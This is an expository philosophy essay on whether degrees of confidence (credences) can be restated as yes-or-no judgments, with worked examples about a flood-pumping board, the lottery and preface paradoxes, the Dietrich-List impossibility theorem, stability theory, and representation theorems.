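# Credences and yes-or-no judgments: whether each can be restated as the other when beliefs are ascribed to people, groups and AI systems

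## Judgments, credences and the claim that each can be restated as the other

Philosophers describe much of what goes on in a mind in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and it can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance that an agent takes towards a proposition, such as believing, doubting or fearing it. The ascription "Maria fears that it will rain" specifies an attitude (fear) and a content (that it will rain), and either can vary while the other stays the same. Much of the dispute over how belief relates to confidence is about whether a number such as 70% belongs to the content of an opinion or to the attitude.

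A judgment, or outright belief, is a yes-or-no attitude in which the agent accepts a proposition, rejects it or does neither. A credence is a degree of confidence, which philosophers usually measure on a scale from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, explains the difference with a distinction that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew in 1950. One can classify a room as warm or cold, say that it is warmer than another room, or give its temperature as a number. Opinions can be described in the same three ways. A person can believe that fusion power is viable, be more confident of fission than of fusion, or have a credence of 0.9 in fusion.

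Titelbaum's main example is a physicist who believes that fusion is viable and also believes that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes several times a day but would not stake it on fusion. After reading discouraging research on reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly. An observer who could speak only of belief, disbelief and suspended judgment would say nothing false about her, but would miss that she is more confident in her brakes than in fusion and that her confidence in fusion has fallen.

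Desires divide in a similar way. A preference ranks one option above another. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, which lets the agent weigh outcomes by how likely they are. Options count as propositions too, since someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers it to be true that they drink tea. List and Pettit use "preference" differently in *Group agency*, a book defending the view that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents. According to Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, a master's thesis that sets out their theory and disputes it, they apply the word to any desire that does not come in degrees, just as they apply "judgment" to any belief that does not. In their sense, an agent can have a preference about a single proposition. The claim about preferences examined below uses the economists' sense, a comparison of two options.

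### A board that must forecast rain

Suppose three people form the board of a flood pumping station. Each evening they must say whether heavy rain will fall overnight, and then decide whether to run the pumps in advance. Pumping costs £8,000 in fuel and overtime. If heavy rain falls and they haven't pumped, it does £10,000 of damage, all of which pumping would have prevented. Each member wants only to minimise the station's expected cost, so each member's utility for an outcome is the money lost, with a minus sign. The expected damage with the pumps off is the member's credence in heavy rain multiplied by £10,000.

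| Member | Credence in heavy rain | Answer to "Will it rain heavily?" | Expected damage with the pumps off | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.9 | Yes | £9,000 | Run the pumps |
| Engineer | 0.7 | Yes | £7,000 | Leave them off |
| Treasurer | 0.2 | No | £2,000 | Leave them off |

The chair and the engineer give the same answer about the rain and want the same thing for the station, yet they vote on opposite sides. A clerk who wrote down only their yes-or-no answers could not explain this. Their credences explain it, because £8,000 lies between the chair's £9,000 and the engineer's £7,000.

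### The two claims

The clerk has a way out that needs no second kind of attitude. Instead of asking whether it will rain heavily, she can ask each member how probable heavy rain is, and minute the answer as a judgment: the engineer judges that heavy rain is 70% probable. Likewise she can minute the chair's preference as the judgment that running the pumps is preferable to leaving them off. Put generally, the two claims are these:

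- A credence of *x* in the proposition *p* can be restated as the judgment that *p* has probability *x*.
- A preference for *A* over *B* can be restated as the judgment that *A* is preferable to *B*.

If Cr stands for credence, J for judgment and Pr for probability, the first rule turns Cr(*p*) = *x* into J[Pr(*p*) = *x*]. The number *x*, which measured how firmly the agent holds *p*, becomes part of the content of a yes-or-no judgment. That content is now a proposition about a probability rather than about the weather. The rule doesn't specify which kind of probability this is. One answer is that a credence is a belief about evidential probability, or how strongly the evidence supports *p*.

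The rule for preferences makes a larger change. A credence and a probability judgment both represent how things are. A preference is a motivational attitude, meaning that it moves the agent to act, and the rule replaces it with an attitude that represents one thing as better than another. Someone could therefore consistently accept the claim about credences and reject the claim about preferences.

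Both rules also work in reverse. If the engineer judges that heavy rain is 70% probable, we can infer that her credence in it is 0.7. Her plain judgment that it will rain heavily contains no number, so linking it to a credence requires a different principle, such as the threshold rule, under which an agent believes a proposition when the agent's credence in it is high enough.

In the theory of attitude aggregation that List and Pettit rely on, as Kang describes it, each member of a group takes a positive or negative attitude to every proposition on an agenda, and a rule such as majority voting turns those attitudes into the group's attitudes. If a credence can be restated as a judgment about a probability, the theory can also cover graded opinions, since "heavy rain is 70% probable" can go on the agenda like any other proposition. If it can't, a theory of yes-or-no attitudes leaves out part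 of what the members think.

### Reduction, equivalence and modelling

Someone who holds that credences "are" probability judgments, or that one can "express" the former as the latter, might mean any of three things.

Reduction is the claim that one attitude is nothing more than the other. If credences reduce to judgments, the engineer has a single state of mind, the judgment that heavy rain is 70% probable, and "credence of 0.7" is another name for it. This view, that every credence is a thought about how probable something is, is one of three accounts of credences that Lennertz (2025) describes. The second treats credences as theoretical posits that help to explain behaviour, not as real states of mind. Philosophers have associated it with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the theory of subjective probability, although Lennertz doubts that either of them went so far. The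 third treats credences as attitudes of a basic kind, which may reduce to states of the brain but do not reduce to any other attitude. Some philosophers have defended the opposite reduction, in which judgments are nothing more than credences of a certain sort. Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability*, observes that earlier work tended to favour a reduction one way or the other, whereas it is now common to treat belief and credence as each worth studying in its own right.

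Credences and judgments about probability are equivalent if an agent has a credence of *x* in *p* exactly when the agent judges that *p* has probability *x*. Equivalence is weaker than identity, because two attitudes could always occur together and still be distinct. A single agent who has one attitude without the other would refute the equivalence, so its defenders often have to restrict it, for example to agents who are rational or who have the concept of probability.

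Modelling holds if an observer can record all of an agent's attitudes of one kind in the vocabulary of the other kind and recover the originals from the record. It doesn't require the agent to be in any states beyond those that everyone already grants. We can test it by looking for two agents whose original attitudes differ but whose records are the same. Plain answers to "Will it rain heavily?" fail this test, because the chair and the engineer are both recorded as "yes". The minute in terms of probability judgments passes, at least for this proposition, because the chair's entry contains 90% and the engineer's contains 70%.

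A temperature can be modelled as a set of yes-or-no answers without being reducible to them. Suppose a room is at 18.4 degrees. An observer can record this without writing down a temperature, by answering whether the room is at least 18 degrees (yes), at least 19 (no), at least 18.4 (yes), at least 18.5 (no), and so on. If there is a question for every value on the scale, the answers fix the temperature exactly, and the temperature fixes the answers. But the room would be just as warm if no one had asked, and nobody would conclude that its warmth consists of answers or that something in the room corresponds to each of them.

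The mercury in a working thermometer stands at a certain height exactly when the room has a certain temperature. This is an equivalence but not a reduction, because a height in millimetres is not a temperature. Physics does provide a reduction, since on the usual textbook account the temperature of a simple gas is nothing more than the average energy of motion of its molecules. The evidence for this came from a theory of what gases are made of, and could not have come from recording temperatures, however skilfully.

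The same holds for opinions. If the engineer's credence is identical with a probability judgment, then she has the one exactly when she has the other, and if that is true of everyone, a record of probability judgments will capture every credence. None of these inferences works in reverse. The clerk can minute a credence of 0.7 as "70% probable" whether or not the engineer has ever formed a judgment about a probability. An objection may therefore defeat the reduction without showing that the clerk's minutes are inaccurate.

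Credences often enter the literature as a modelling device. Titelbaum names two principles that all Bayesian theories of knowledge and belief share: agents have attitudes that real numbers can usefully represent, and rationality constrains those numbers in ways close to the laws of probability. One can accept the first, descriptive principle without supposing that agents have numbers in their heads. Titelbaum reports being more confident that human activity has warmed the planet than that it has not, and more confident that the Democrats will lose the next presidential election than that they will win it. But he may be unable to compare his confidence in the warming with his confidence in the loss. Any two numbers assigned to those propositions would imply that he is more confident in one or equally confident in both. A record can therefore go wrong by adding something to the agent's state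 of mind as well as by leaving something out.

### What justifies an ascription

Nobody can directly observe a credence of 0.7 in the engineer's head, so ascribing one to her needs some other justification. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers an influential one. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and to predict what it will do on that basis. Dennett counts as an intentional system anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) quotes this passage and builds on it. People and complex animals meet the criterion, but a volcano does not, because physical laws and mechanisms predict it better than ascribing desires to it would.

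List's own definition of an intentional agent has three conditions. The agent has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its environment to bring about what it wants, given what it believes. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require a brain, and List applies it to firms and robots as well as to people. The pumping-station board may satisfy it as a group if it adopts a forecast, aims to keep the basin from flooding, and switches the pumps on and off accordingly.

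The definition requires states that encode how things are, but it does not specify their format. A credence of 0.7 in heavy rain would meet the requirement as well as the judgment that heavy rain is 70% probable. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, an earlier paper on groups, List allows that collective beliefs and desires may also be either yes-or-no or a matter of degree. Showing that something is an agent therefore does not show which kind of attitude it has.

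Betting behaviour seems to be a more direct guide to credences, but it also depends on what the bettor wants. List gives the example of a ticket that pays one dollar if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. For a buyer whose credence in the win is 0.6, the expected payoff is 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0, or 60 cents. List states the assumption that the buyer cares only about the expected payoff and does not mind risk. Such a buyer will pay up to 60 cents for the ticket and will not sell it for less. A buyer who disliked risk might offer 60 cents with a credence of 0.7. What people do is evidence about their credences and utilities jointly, so an observer must assume something about one to infer the other.

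That leaves an interpreter with much freedom. The engineer's vote against pumping fits a credence of 0.7 and a wish to save money, but it also fits certainty that a flood is coming and a wish to see one. List and Pettit limit this freedom with three standards of rationality that an agent must meet, which Kang sets out. Attitude-to-fact standards require beliefs to fit the world, so an engineer whose forecast never changed, whatever the barometer did, would be a poor candidate for having beliefs about rain. Attitude-to-attitude standards require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with one another and its desires to be jointly realisable. Attitude-to-action standards require the agent to do what its beliefs and desires call for or permit. List and Pettit allow for some lapses, asking a group to meet these standards only as far as it can.

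For judgments, the attitude-to-attitude standard comes from logic. The engineer, for example, should not accept both that it will rain heavily and that it will not. For credences, the standard is coherence, which means conforming to the laws of probability, so her credences in heavy rain and in its absence must add up to 1. Suppose they were 0.7 and 0.6. If she bet as List's buyer does, she would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains heavily and up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she could spend $1.30 on the two tickets and would receive only $1 whether or not it rains heavily.

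It may be useful to ascribe attitudes to something that meets the standards, but a sceptic can reply that those attitudes are still fictional. List argues against this in the case of group agents. Suppose we cannot explain how certain organised groups behave without ascribing agency to them, and that needing a property to explain a thing's behaviour gives us provisional grounds for thinking that the thing has it. Then we have provisional grounds for thinking that those groups are agents. List compares our reasons for believing in gravity and electromagnetic fields. The grounds are provisional because better theories may come along, and they extend only to cases where the ascription is indispensable. This excludes, for example, the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment.

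The same argument gives a more limited result when applied to credences. The chair and the engineer both judge that it will rain heavily, so explaining why they vote differently requires some further difference between them. A difference in credence would explain it. So would one of them judging heavy rain 90% probable and the other judging it 70% probable, if each acts on such a judgment as they would on the matching credence. As long as they do, no record of their votes or bets can show which explanation is correct. Telling the explanations apart would require an agent who acts differently on a probability judgment than on the matching credence, or one who has a credence but makes no judgment about probability.

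## From credences to judgments by a threshold

Under the threshold rule, an agent believes a proposition *p* if and only if Cr(*p*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is a fixed number above one half. A threshold of 0.7 reproduces every answer in the board's table, including the engineer's "yes", since her credence in heavy rain is 0.7, and the treasurer's "no", since her credence that heavy rain will not fall is 0.8. At a threshold of 0.85 only the chair would have an answer, and at 0.95 all three members would suspend judgment.

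Philosophers call the rule the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, and Richard Foley is one of its main defenders. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson distinguishes two claims that go by this name. The first is a reduction, which says that believing *p* is just having a high enough credence in *p*. The second is a norm, which says that an agent ought to believe *p* if and only if the agent has a rational high credence in *p*. Jackson points out that the norm is trivial if the reduction is correct, because nobody could have the credence without the belief. The norm therefore mainly interests dualists, who regard belief and credence as separate states of mind.

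Both claims need a value for *t*, and it is hard to defend one value over its neighbours. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson have proposed the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618. Other philosophers let the threshold rise with the stakes, so that believing that the brakes will work takes more confidence than believing that fusion is viable. The drawback is that someone can lose a belief without becoming less confident, just because more now depends on it. Jackson (2018) argues in *Belief and credence* that if a body of evidence permits a range of credences, say from 0.93 to 0.97, and the threshold falls inside that range, the same evidence permits either believing or not believing.

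### The lottery and the preface

Two logical standards apply to a person's beliefs taken together. The beliefs should be consistent, meaning that they could all be true at once, and closed under logical consequence, meaning that the person also believes everything that follows from them in combination. The threshold rule guarantees a weak version of each for a coherent agent. If *p* entails *q*, the agent is at least as confident of *q* as of *p*, and so believes *q* if they believe *p*. Because Cr(*p*) and Cr(not-*p*) add up to 1, the agent cannot believe both *p* and not-*p* when *t* is above one half. But closure can fail when a conclusion needs several premises, because the conclusion can be less probable than each premise. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of two independent propositions has a credence of about 0.90 in their conjunction. At a threshold of 0.95, that person believes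 each proposition but does not believe that both are true.

In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a threshold rule produces inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold *t* is 0.95. The agent's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so she believes it will lose, and she believes the same of tickets 2 to 100. She is also certain that some ticket will win, so her 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Nor are her beliefs closed under conjunction, since her credence that the first *k* tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/100. She therefore believes that tickets 1 to 5 will all lose (0.95) but does not believe that tickets 1 to 6 will all lose (0.94).

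So as long as a credence of 0.95 is enough for belief, her beliefs will be inconsistent. If she keeps closure, she must also believe that no ticket will win. Her credence in that is 0, so a high credence is no longer necessary for belief. If she gives up closure, she can avoid that belief, but the other 101 are still jointly inconsistent. To make them consistent, she would have to stop believing that a particular ticket will lose, even though her credence that it will is 0.99, and that means giving up the threshold. The same problem arises for a higher threshold if the lottery is larger. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List 2018) uses a lottery with a million tickets, where the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999999.

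In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her carefully researched book. But every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, considers a book of 100 claims, with a credence of 0.99 in each. The author's credence that the whole book is correct could then be anything from 0 to 0.99, depending on how the claims are related. If they are independent, it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. For a book of 300 independent claims, it is about 0.049, so her credence that the book contains a mistake is about 0.951. At a threshold of 0.95, she therefore believes each of the 300 claims and the preface, which cannot all be true.

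The author faces the same choice as the ticket holder, but she has to give up more to stay consistent. Many people accept that one should not believe that ticket 1 will lose, only that it very probably will. But the claims in the book are ordinary, well-supported beliefs, and if the author has to give them up, most of us have to give up most of what we believe. If she keeps those beliefs and closure, she must believe that her book is free of mistakes, even though her credence in that is only 0.049.

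Jackson thinks the lottery paradox counts against the claim that high credence is sufficient for rational belief, and the preface paradox counts against the claim that it is necessary. She describes one response that keeps only the sufficiency claim, so the author may believe her whole book despite her low credence in it. With the numbers above, this does not remove the contradiction, because a credence of 0.951 that the book contains an error still calls for believing that it does.

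Lara Buchak also gives a counterexample to sufficiency that doesn't involve a lottery. You leave your phone in a seminar room with Jake and Barbara, and come back to find it stolen. All you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91, yet many people think you should not believe he did, because none of your evidence concerns Jake in particular. A threshold of 0.95 rules out the belief here, but wouldn't if men were twenty times as likely to steal phones, since 20/21 is just over 0.95. Some defenders of the threshold accept that one may believe such things on statistics alone.

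### A theorem about every such rule

Perhaps a rule other than a threshold could turn credences into beliefs without the paradoxes. Dietrich and List examine all possible rules at once. A rule here takes an agent's coherent credences in a set of propositions and returns the propositions the agent believes. They state four conditions one might want a rule to meet, and the 0.95 threshold meets three of them.

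| Condition | What it requires | The 0.95 threshold in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every coherent set of credences | Met |
| Consistency and completeness | The beliefs can all be true together, and the agent believes either *p* or not-*p* for each proposition in the set | Not met: the beliefs about the tickets conflict, and the agent has no belief about whether the winning number is even |
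| Propositionwise independence | Whether the agent believes *p* depends only on the credence in *p* | Met: 0.99 is enough for any ticket |
| Certainty preservation | If every credence is already 0 or 1, the agent believes exactly the propositions with credence 1 | Met |

They prove that no rule meets all four conditions unless the set of propositions is very simple. The theorem applies to any set that contains the negations and conjunctions of its members and includes more than one proposition (not counting negations) that could be either true or false. They derive it from theorems about how a group can combine its members' judgments.

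Dietrich and List acknowledge that completeness is an unreasonable demand, because suspending judgment is not irrational. They therefore replace it with closure. The only rule that meets the new conditions is to believe a proposition if and only if your credence in it is exactly 1.

The 100-ticket lottery illustrates why the standard for belief cannot be lower than 1. Suppose a credence of 0.95 is enough for belief. The agent then believes that none of tickets 1 to 5 will win, and that none of tickets 6 to 10 will. By closure she believes that none of tickets 1 to 10 will win, although her credence in that is only 0.90. Independence allows different standards for different propositions, but Dietrich and List show that closure forces a single standard on a set as rich as this one, so 0.90 must be enough for every proposition in it. She therefore also believes that none of tickets 11 to 20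 will win, and by closure that none of tickets 1 to 20 will (0.80). Two more rounds extend this belief to tickets 1 to 40 (0.60) and then 1 to 80 (0.20). She now believes that the winner is among tickets 81 to 100. But her credence that none of those twenty tickets will win is 0.80, which is already enough for belief, so she believes that too. Each round doubles the amount of doubt compatible with belief, and any standard below 1 leads to a contradiction in the same way.

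Dietrich and List see little promise in rejecting universal domain or certainty preservation. Refusing to apply the rule to lottery-like credences is hard to justify except as a way of avoiding the paradox. Without certainty preservation, the other original conditions allow only rules that return the same beliefs whatever the credences are. The repairs that philosophers have defended reject other conditions.

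### Belief as credence 1 in a context

One can accept the result and identify belief with credence 1. This gives up only one of the original four conditions, completeness. Beliefs are then consistent and closed, because if two propositions each have credence 1, so does their conjunction. In the lottery, the agent does not believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

The obvious objection is that we are certain of very little. Jackson adds that, under ordinary decision theory, someone with credence 1 in a proposition should bet on it at any odds, which few of us would do for most of our beliefs. Roger Clarke answers by making credences relative to a context, and Greco defends a related view. Roughly, a context determines which possibilities the agent takes seriously, and she divides her credence among those alone. While driving, Titelbaum's physicist ignores the possibility of brake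 failure, so her credence that the car will stop is 1. If someone offers her a bet on it at a million to one, she starts to take brake failure seriously, and her credence falls below 1. Similarly, a person who leaves a lottery win out of next year's budget believes that her ticket will lose while she is budgeting, but not when she looks down the list of all 100 tickets.

That answers the objection about bets, but Jackson also objects that we are more confident of some beliefs than of others. In any context where the physicist believes both that her brakes will work and that fusion is viable, she has credence 1 in both, and her credences in them differ only in other contexts. We also can't work out what she believes from a single list of credences, because she has a different list for each context.

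### Stability

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps consistency and closure while allowing belief at credences below 1. As Dietrich and List explain, a proposition is stable if an agent's credence in it would stay above one half whatever she learned that was consistent with it. The agent picks a stable proposition, takes her credence in it as the threshold, and believes every proposition in which her credence is at least that high. The threshold therefore depends on her credences as a whole.

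Suppose the treasurer distinguishes three kinds of night: dry (0.45), light rain (0.35) and heavy rain (0.20). "It will be dry" is not stable, because her credence in it is below one half. Her credence in "It will be dry or rain lightly" is 0.80. Learning that the night will not be dry would lower that credence more than any other news consistent with the proposition, but only to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. So the proposition is stable, and she may believe that heavy rain will not fall. A quick test for stability is whether each outcome the proposition allows is more probable than all the outcomes it excludes put together. Here 0.45 and 0.35 both exceed 0.20.

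Now suppose that she divides dry nights into ten equally probable kinds, perhaps by temperature, with a credence of 0.045 in each. Her credence in heavy rain is still 0.20. To be stable, a proposition that allows any of the ten kinds must exclude less than 0.045 in total. Every outcome has a probability of at least 0.045, so such a proposition can't exclude any of them. A proposition that allows none of the ten kinds excludes at least 0.45, which is more than her credence in either kind of rain, so it isn't stable. The only stable proposition is the trivial one that one of the twelve outcomes will occur, and she can no longer believe that heavy rain will not fall.

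Leitgeb rejects the independence condition. Two treasurers could both distinguish the twelve outcomes and have a credence of 0.80 that heavy rain will not fall. If one of them puts all of the 0.45 on a single kind of dry night, she may have the belief, while the other, who spreads it evenly, may not. Leitgeb acknowledges "a strong form of sensitivity of belief to context" and defends it. This view has some merit, since which distinctions matter depends on the question one is asking. Someone who asks only whether ticket 1 will win may believe that it will lose, whereas someone who asks which of the 100 tickets will win may not. It is harder to accept that the treasurer should change her mind about floods because she has started sorting dry nights by temperature.

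Dietrich and List regard giving up independence as the least unpalatable option, and they describe other rules that give it up. An agent could apply a threshold only to certain premises and deduce her other beliefs from them. Suppose *p*, *q* and *r* are each true in two of three equally probable situations, and no situation makes all three true. With these as premises and a threshold of 2/3, the agent believes each of them and deduces their conjunction, in which her credence is 0. She could instead consider propositions in a fixed order, deducing what she can and applying the threshold to the rest. Her beliefs may then depend on the order.

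### Giving up closure

David Christensen, like Kyburg and Foley, keeps the threshold and gives up closure. On his view, rational agents have coherent credences and believe whatever is probable enough, but they need not believe the conjunction of their beliefs. This approach keeps independence, universal domain and certainty preservation, but rejects the requirement of consistency and completeness. Easwaran agrees, and argues that beliefs can be rational even when they are jointly inconsistent.

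The main drawback is that validly deducing a conclusion from several premises one should believe no longer guarantees that one should believe the conclusion. An engineer who has checked 300 components and believes that each one works may be unable to conclude that the station works. A defender of the threshold can reply that she shouldn't draw that conclusion with confidence anyway, and that she can use probability to work out how far to rely on an argument. If her credence in each of *k* premises is at least 0.99, her credence in a conclusion that follows from them should be at least 1 − *k*/100. An argument from three premises is therefore fairly safe, but one from 300 may not be.

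The threshold also limits how serious the inconsistency can be. Dietrich and List prove that if belief requires a credence strictly above (*k* − 1)/*k*, any set of *k* or fewer beliefs is consistent. At a threshold of 0.95, any 19 beliefs can be true together, because the probability that at least one is false is at most 19 × 0.05, or 0.95. Twenty beliefs can conflict. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the beliefs that the winner is not among tickets 1 to 5, not among tickets 6 to 10, and so on up to 100 each have a credence of 0.95, but they cannot all be true.

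If the set of propositions is small enough, this is sufficient for full consistency. Suppose the board considers only whether it will rain heavily, whether the tide will be high, whether both will happen, and the negations of these. Any contradiction among these propositions can be produced with three or fewer of them, so a threshold above 2/3 guarantees consistency. If a member has a credence of 0.7 in heavy rain, 0.7 in a high tide and 0.4 in both, then at a threshold of 0.68 she believes the first two and suspends judgment on whether they will happen together. At 0.55 she would also believe that they won't both happen, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. The threshold needed for consistency rises as she distinguishes more possibilities. It has to be above 0.99 for a lottery of 100 tickets and above 0.999 for a lottery of a thousand.

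### From judgments back to credences

The threshold rule turns each set of credences into one set of judgments, but many sets of credences yield the same judgments, as the chair's and the engineer's did. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and two board members distinguish only between a dry night, light rain and heavy rain. One has a credence of 0.77 in heavy rain and the other has 0.9. Both believe only that it will rain heavily and whatever follows from that, but only the member with the higher credence would run the pumps.

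Easwaran nevertheless tries to derive credences from beliefs. His character Dr. Truthlove has yes-or-no beliefs and does not need degrees of confidence. She cannot rule out some finite set of situations, and a proposition is a set of these situations. She values true beliefs and dislikes false ones, so she scores *R* points for each true belief and loses *W* points for each false one, where *W* is larger than *R*. Propositions that she does not believe score nothing.

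She doesn't know which situation is actual, so she cannot just choose the beliefs with the highest score. But she can rule out any set of beliefs if another set would score at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Easwaran calls her beliefs strongly coherent if no other set beats them in this way. This is a standard for yes-or-no beliefs, unlike the coherence of credences. Strong coherence implies that she never believes both *p* and not-*p*. Exactly one of them would be true, so the pair would always score *R* − *W*, which is less than the zero she would score by believing neither. Strong coherence also implies that if she believes *p*, she believes whatever *p* entails by itself. If *p* entails *q* and she believed *p* without believing *q*, she could replace her belief in *p* with a belief in *q*. Her score would never be lower, and it would be higher wherever *q*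 is true and *p* is false.

Probability enters as a way of testing for strong coherence. If *P* is any probability function, the expected score of believing *p* is

*R* × *P*(*p*) − *W* × (1 − *P*(*p*)),

and this is positive exactly when *P*(*p*) is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). So the beliefs with the highest expected score are those picked out by a threshold of *W*/(*R* + *W*). Easwaran says that *P* represents a set of beliefs if the set includes every proposition above this threshold and none below it. (Propositions exactly at the threshold may go either way.) If *P* also gives every situation some probability, the beliefs are strongly coherent, because any set that beat them would have a higher expected score.

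This gives a reason for the threshold, which the Lockean thesis did not. If a false belief is nineteen times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. It also explains how inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose Truthlove believes of each of the 100 lottery tickets that it will lose. Whichever ticket wins, 99 of these beliefs are true and one is false. Together they score 99*R* − 19*R*, or 80*R*, so Truthlove would be worse off without them.

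To replace credences altogether, Easwaran would need the converse result, that every strongly coherent set of beliefs has a probability function that represents it. This holds when there are three situations or fewer. With four, it holds whenever *W* is more than three times *R*, but fails for some other values. With more than four, he only conjectures that a similar condition, or a stricter standard of coherence, would be enough.

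Even when a probability function represents someone's beliefs, it is usually not the only one that does. Easwaran proves that if no proposition's probability falls exactly on the threshold, infinitely many functions represent the same beliefs. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and the treasurer believes that heavy rain will not fall but has no other belief about the weather beyond the trivial one. Probabilities of 0.45 for a dry night, 0.35 for light rain and 0.20 for heavy rain represent her beliefs, and so do probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05.

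The choice between the two sets of probabilities matters once she learns something. Bayesians hold that an agent who learns *E* should conditionalize, which means setting her new credence in *p* to her old credence in *p* given *E*. Suppose she learns that the night will not be dry. On the first set, the probability of light rain rises to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, and she should suspend judgment. On the second, it rises to 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93, and she should believe that the rain will be light. Her present beliefs do not determine which she should do, and Easwaran leaves open what rule for learning should replace conditionalization.

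He can say that in practice people have far more beliefs than this, and that a rich pattern of beliefs narrows the range. He suggests that greater confidence in *p* than in *q* shows up in compound beliefs. For example, an agent may believe *p*-and-*r* but not *q*-and-*r*. Compound beliefs can also distinguish the two board members who disagreed about the pumps. Suppose both also have beliefs about a 100-ticket lottery that they treat as fair and unconnected with the weather. The member with a credence of 0.9 in heavy rain has a credence of 0.9 × 0.84, or 0.756, that it will rain heavily and none of tickets 1 to 16 will win, so she believes it. With tickets 1 to 17 the figure is 0.747, so she does not. Together, these results place her credence in heavy rain between about 0.893 and 0.904. Her colleague, whose credence is 0.77, believes the conjunction for tickets 1 and 2 but not for tickets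 1 to 3.

So beliefs can carry nearly as much information as credences if the agent has enough of them, though a real board member may never have considered any of these conjunctions. We also still need an explanation of how beliefs about lottery tickets could lead someone to vote for running the pumps. Easwaran acknowledges that he has no full account of how beliefs guide action without credences.

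Bayesians sometimes object that some credences are perfectly precise, such as a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. Easwaran replies that Truthlove believes the chance of heads is exactly 1/2, but has no belief about whether the coin will land heads. Chance here is an objective probability that does not depend on her opinion. He thinks that in every convincing example of a precise credence, people have mistaken a belief about an objective probability for a degree of belief.

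## Whether judgment and credence are separate states of mind

Easwaran tries to derive credences from beliefs, and defenders of the threshold rule try to derive beliefs from credences. To assess either project, we need to know what a credence is. Bowen (2023), in *Comparative Beliefs and Imprecise Credences*, points out that this is unclear, since beliefs do not literally come with numbers on them. Philosophers have taken the number to measure an agent's willingness to bet, to be part of the best explanation of the agent's preferences, or to mark a proposition's place in the agent's ranking of propositions by confidence.

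### Bets and preferences

The betting interpretation, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, defines an agent's credence in *p* as the price, in dollars, at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if *p* is true, like the 60-cent ticket in List's example. Disliking risk can change that price, but even someone who cares only about the expected payoff can have a betting price that differs from their credence.

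Suppose the treasurer hardly ever gambles and has a credence of 0.95 that she will place no bets today. A ticket that pays $1 if she places no bets today is worth nothing to her, because buying it would itself be a bet. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* says that in all such cases, the agent's credence in *p* differs from her credence that *p* would be true if she bet on it. A less contrived example is a manager who could bet that a colleague will not resign but expects the colleague to hear about the bet.

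A broader account identifies an agent's credences with the numbers that best explain all of the agent's preferences. Representation theorems support this account by showing that if preferences meet certain conditions, some probability function and utility function together rank the options exactly as the agent does. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. On the usual assumptions about utility, only one probability function fits the agent's preferences.

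Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot explain what degrees of belief are. Real people's preferences often violate the theorems' conditions, so the theorems do not apply to them. Opinions also seem possible without preferences. Philosophers have imagined a Zen monk who has trained himself to be indifferent between all outcomes. He could still be more confident of rain than of snow, although none of his preferences would reflect it. A defender can appeal to the preferences the monk would have if he cared about something, but that change might alter his opinions too.

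### Zynda's second representation

The theorems also leave open whether an agent whose preferences fit a set of probabilities really has those degrees of belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we pair them with a different decision rule. In his example, each new degree of belief is 9 times the old probability plus 1, so the scale runs from 1 to 10. The new rule subtracts 1 from each degree before using it to weight an outcome.

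Applied to the board of the pumping station, where pumping costs £8,000 and heavy rain does £10,000 of damage if the pumps are off, the new numbers are these:

| Member | New degree for heavy rain | New degree for no heavy rain | Weighted loss, pumps off | Weighted loss, pumps on | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 9.1 | 1.9 | £81,000 | £72,000 | Run the pumps |
| Engineer | 7.3 | 3.7 | £63,000 | £72,000 | Leave them off |
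| Treasurer | 2.8 | 8.2 | £18,000 | £72,000 | Leave them off |

The two degrees in each row add up to 11, but a certainty gets only 10, so the degrees break the laws of probability. If they were all divided by 10, a certainty would get 1, but the two would still add up to 1.1. The members nevertheless rank all their options as before, because every weighted loss is exactly nine times the expected loss under the original credences. Their votes or bets could therefore never show which combination of numbers and rule is correct.

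Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Someone who wants to keep the probabilities can treat them as a useful device, hold that only the qualitative facts behind them are real, or argue for them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

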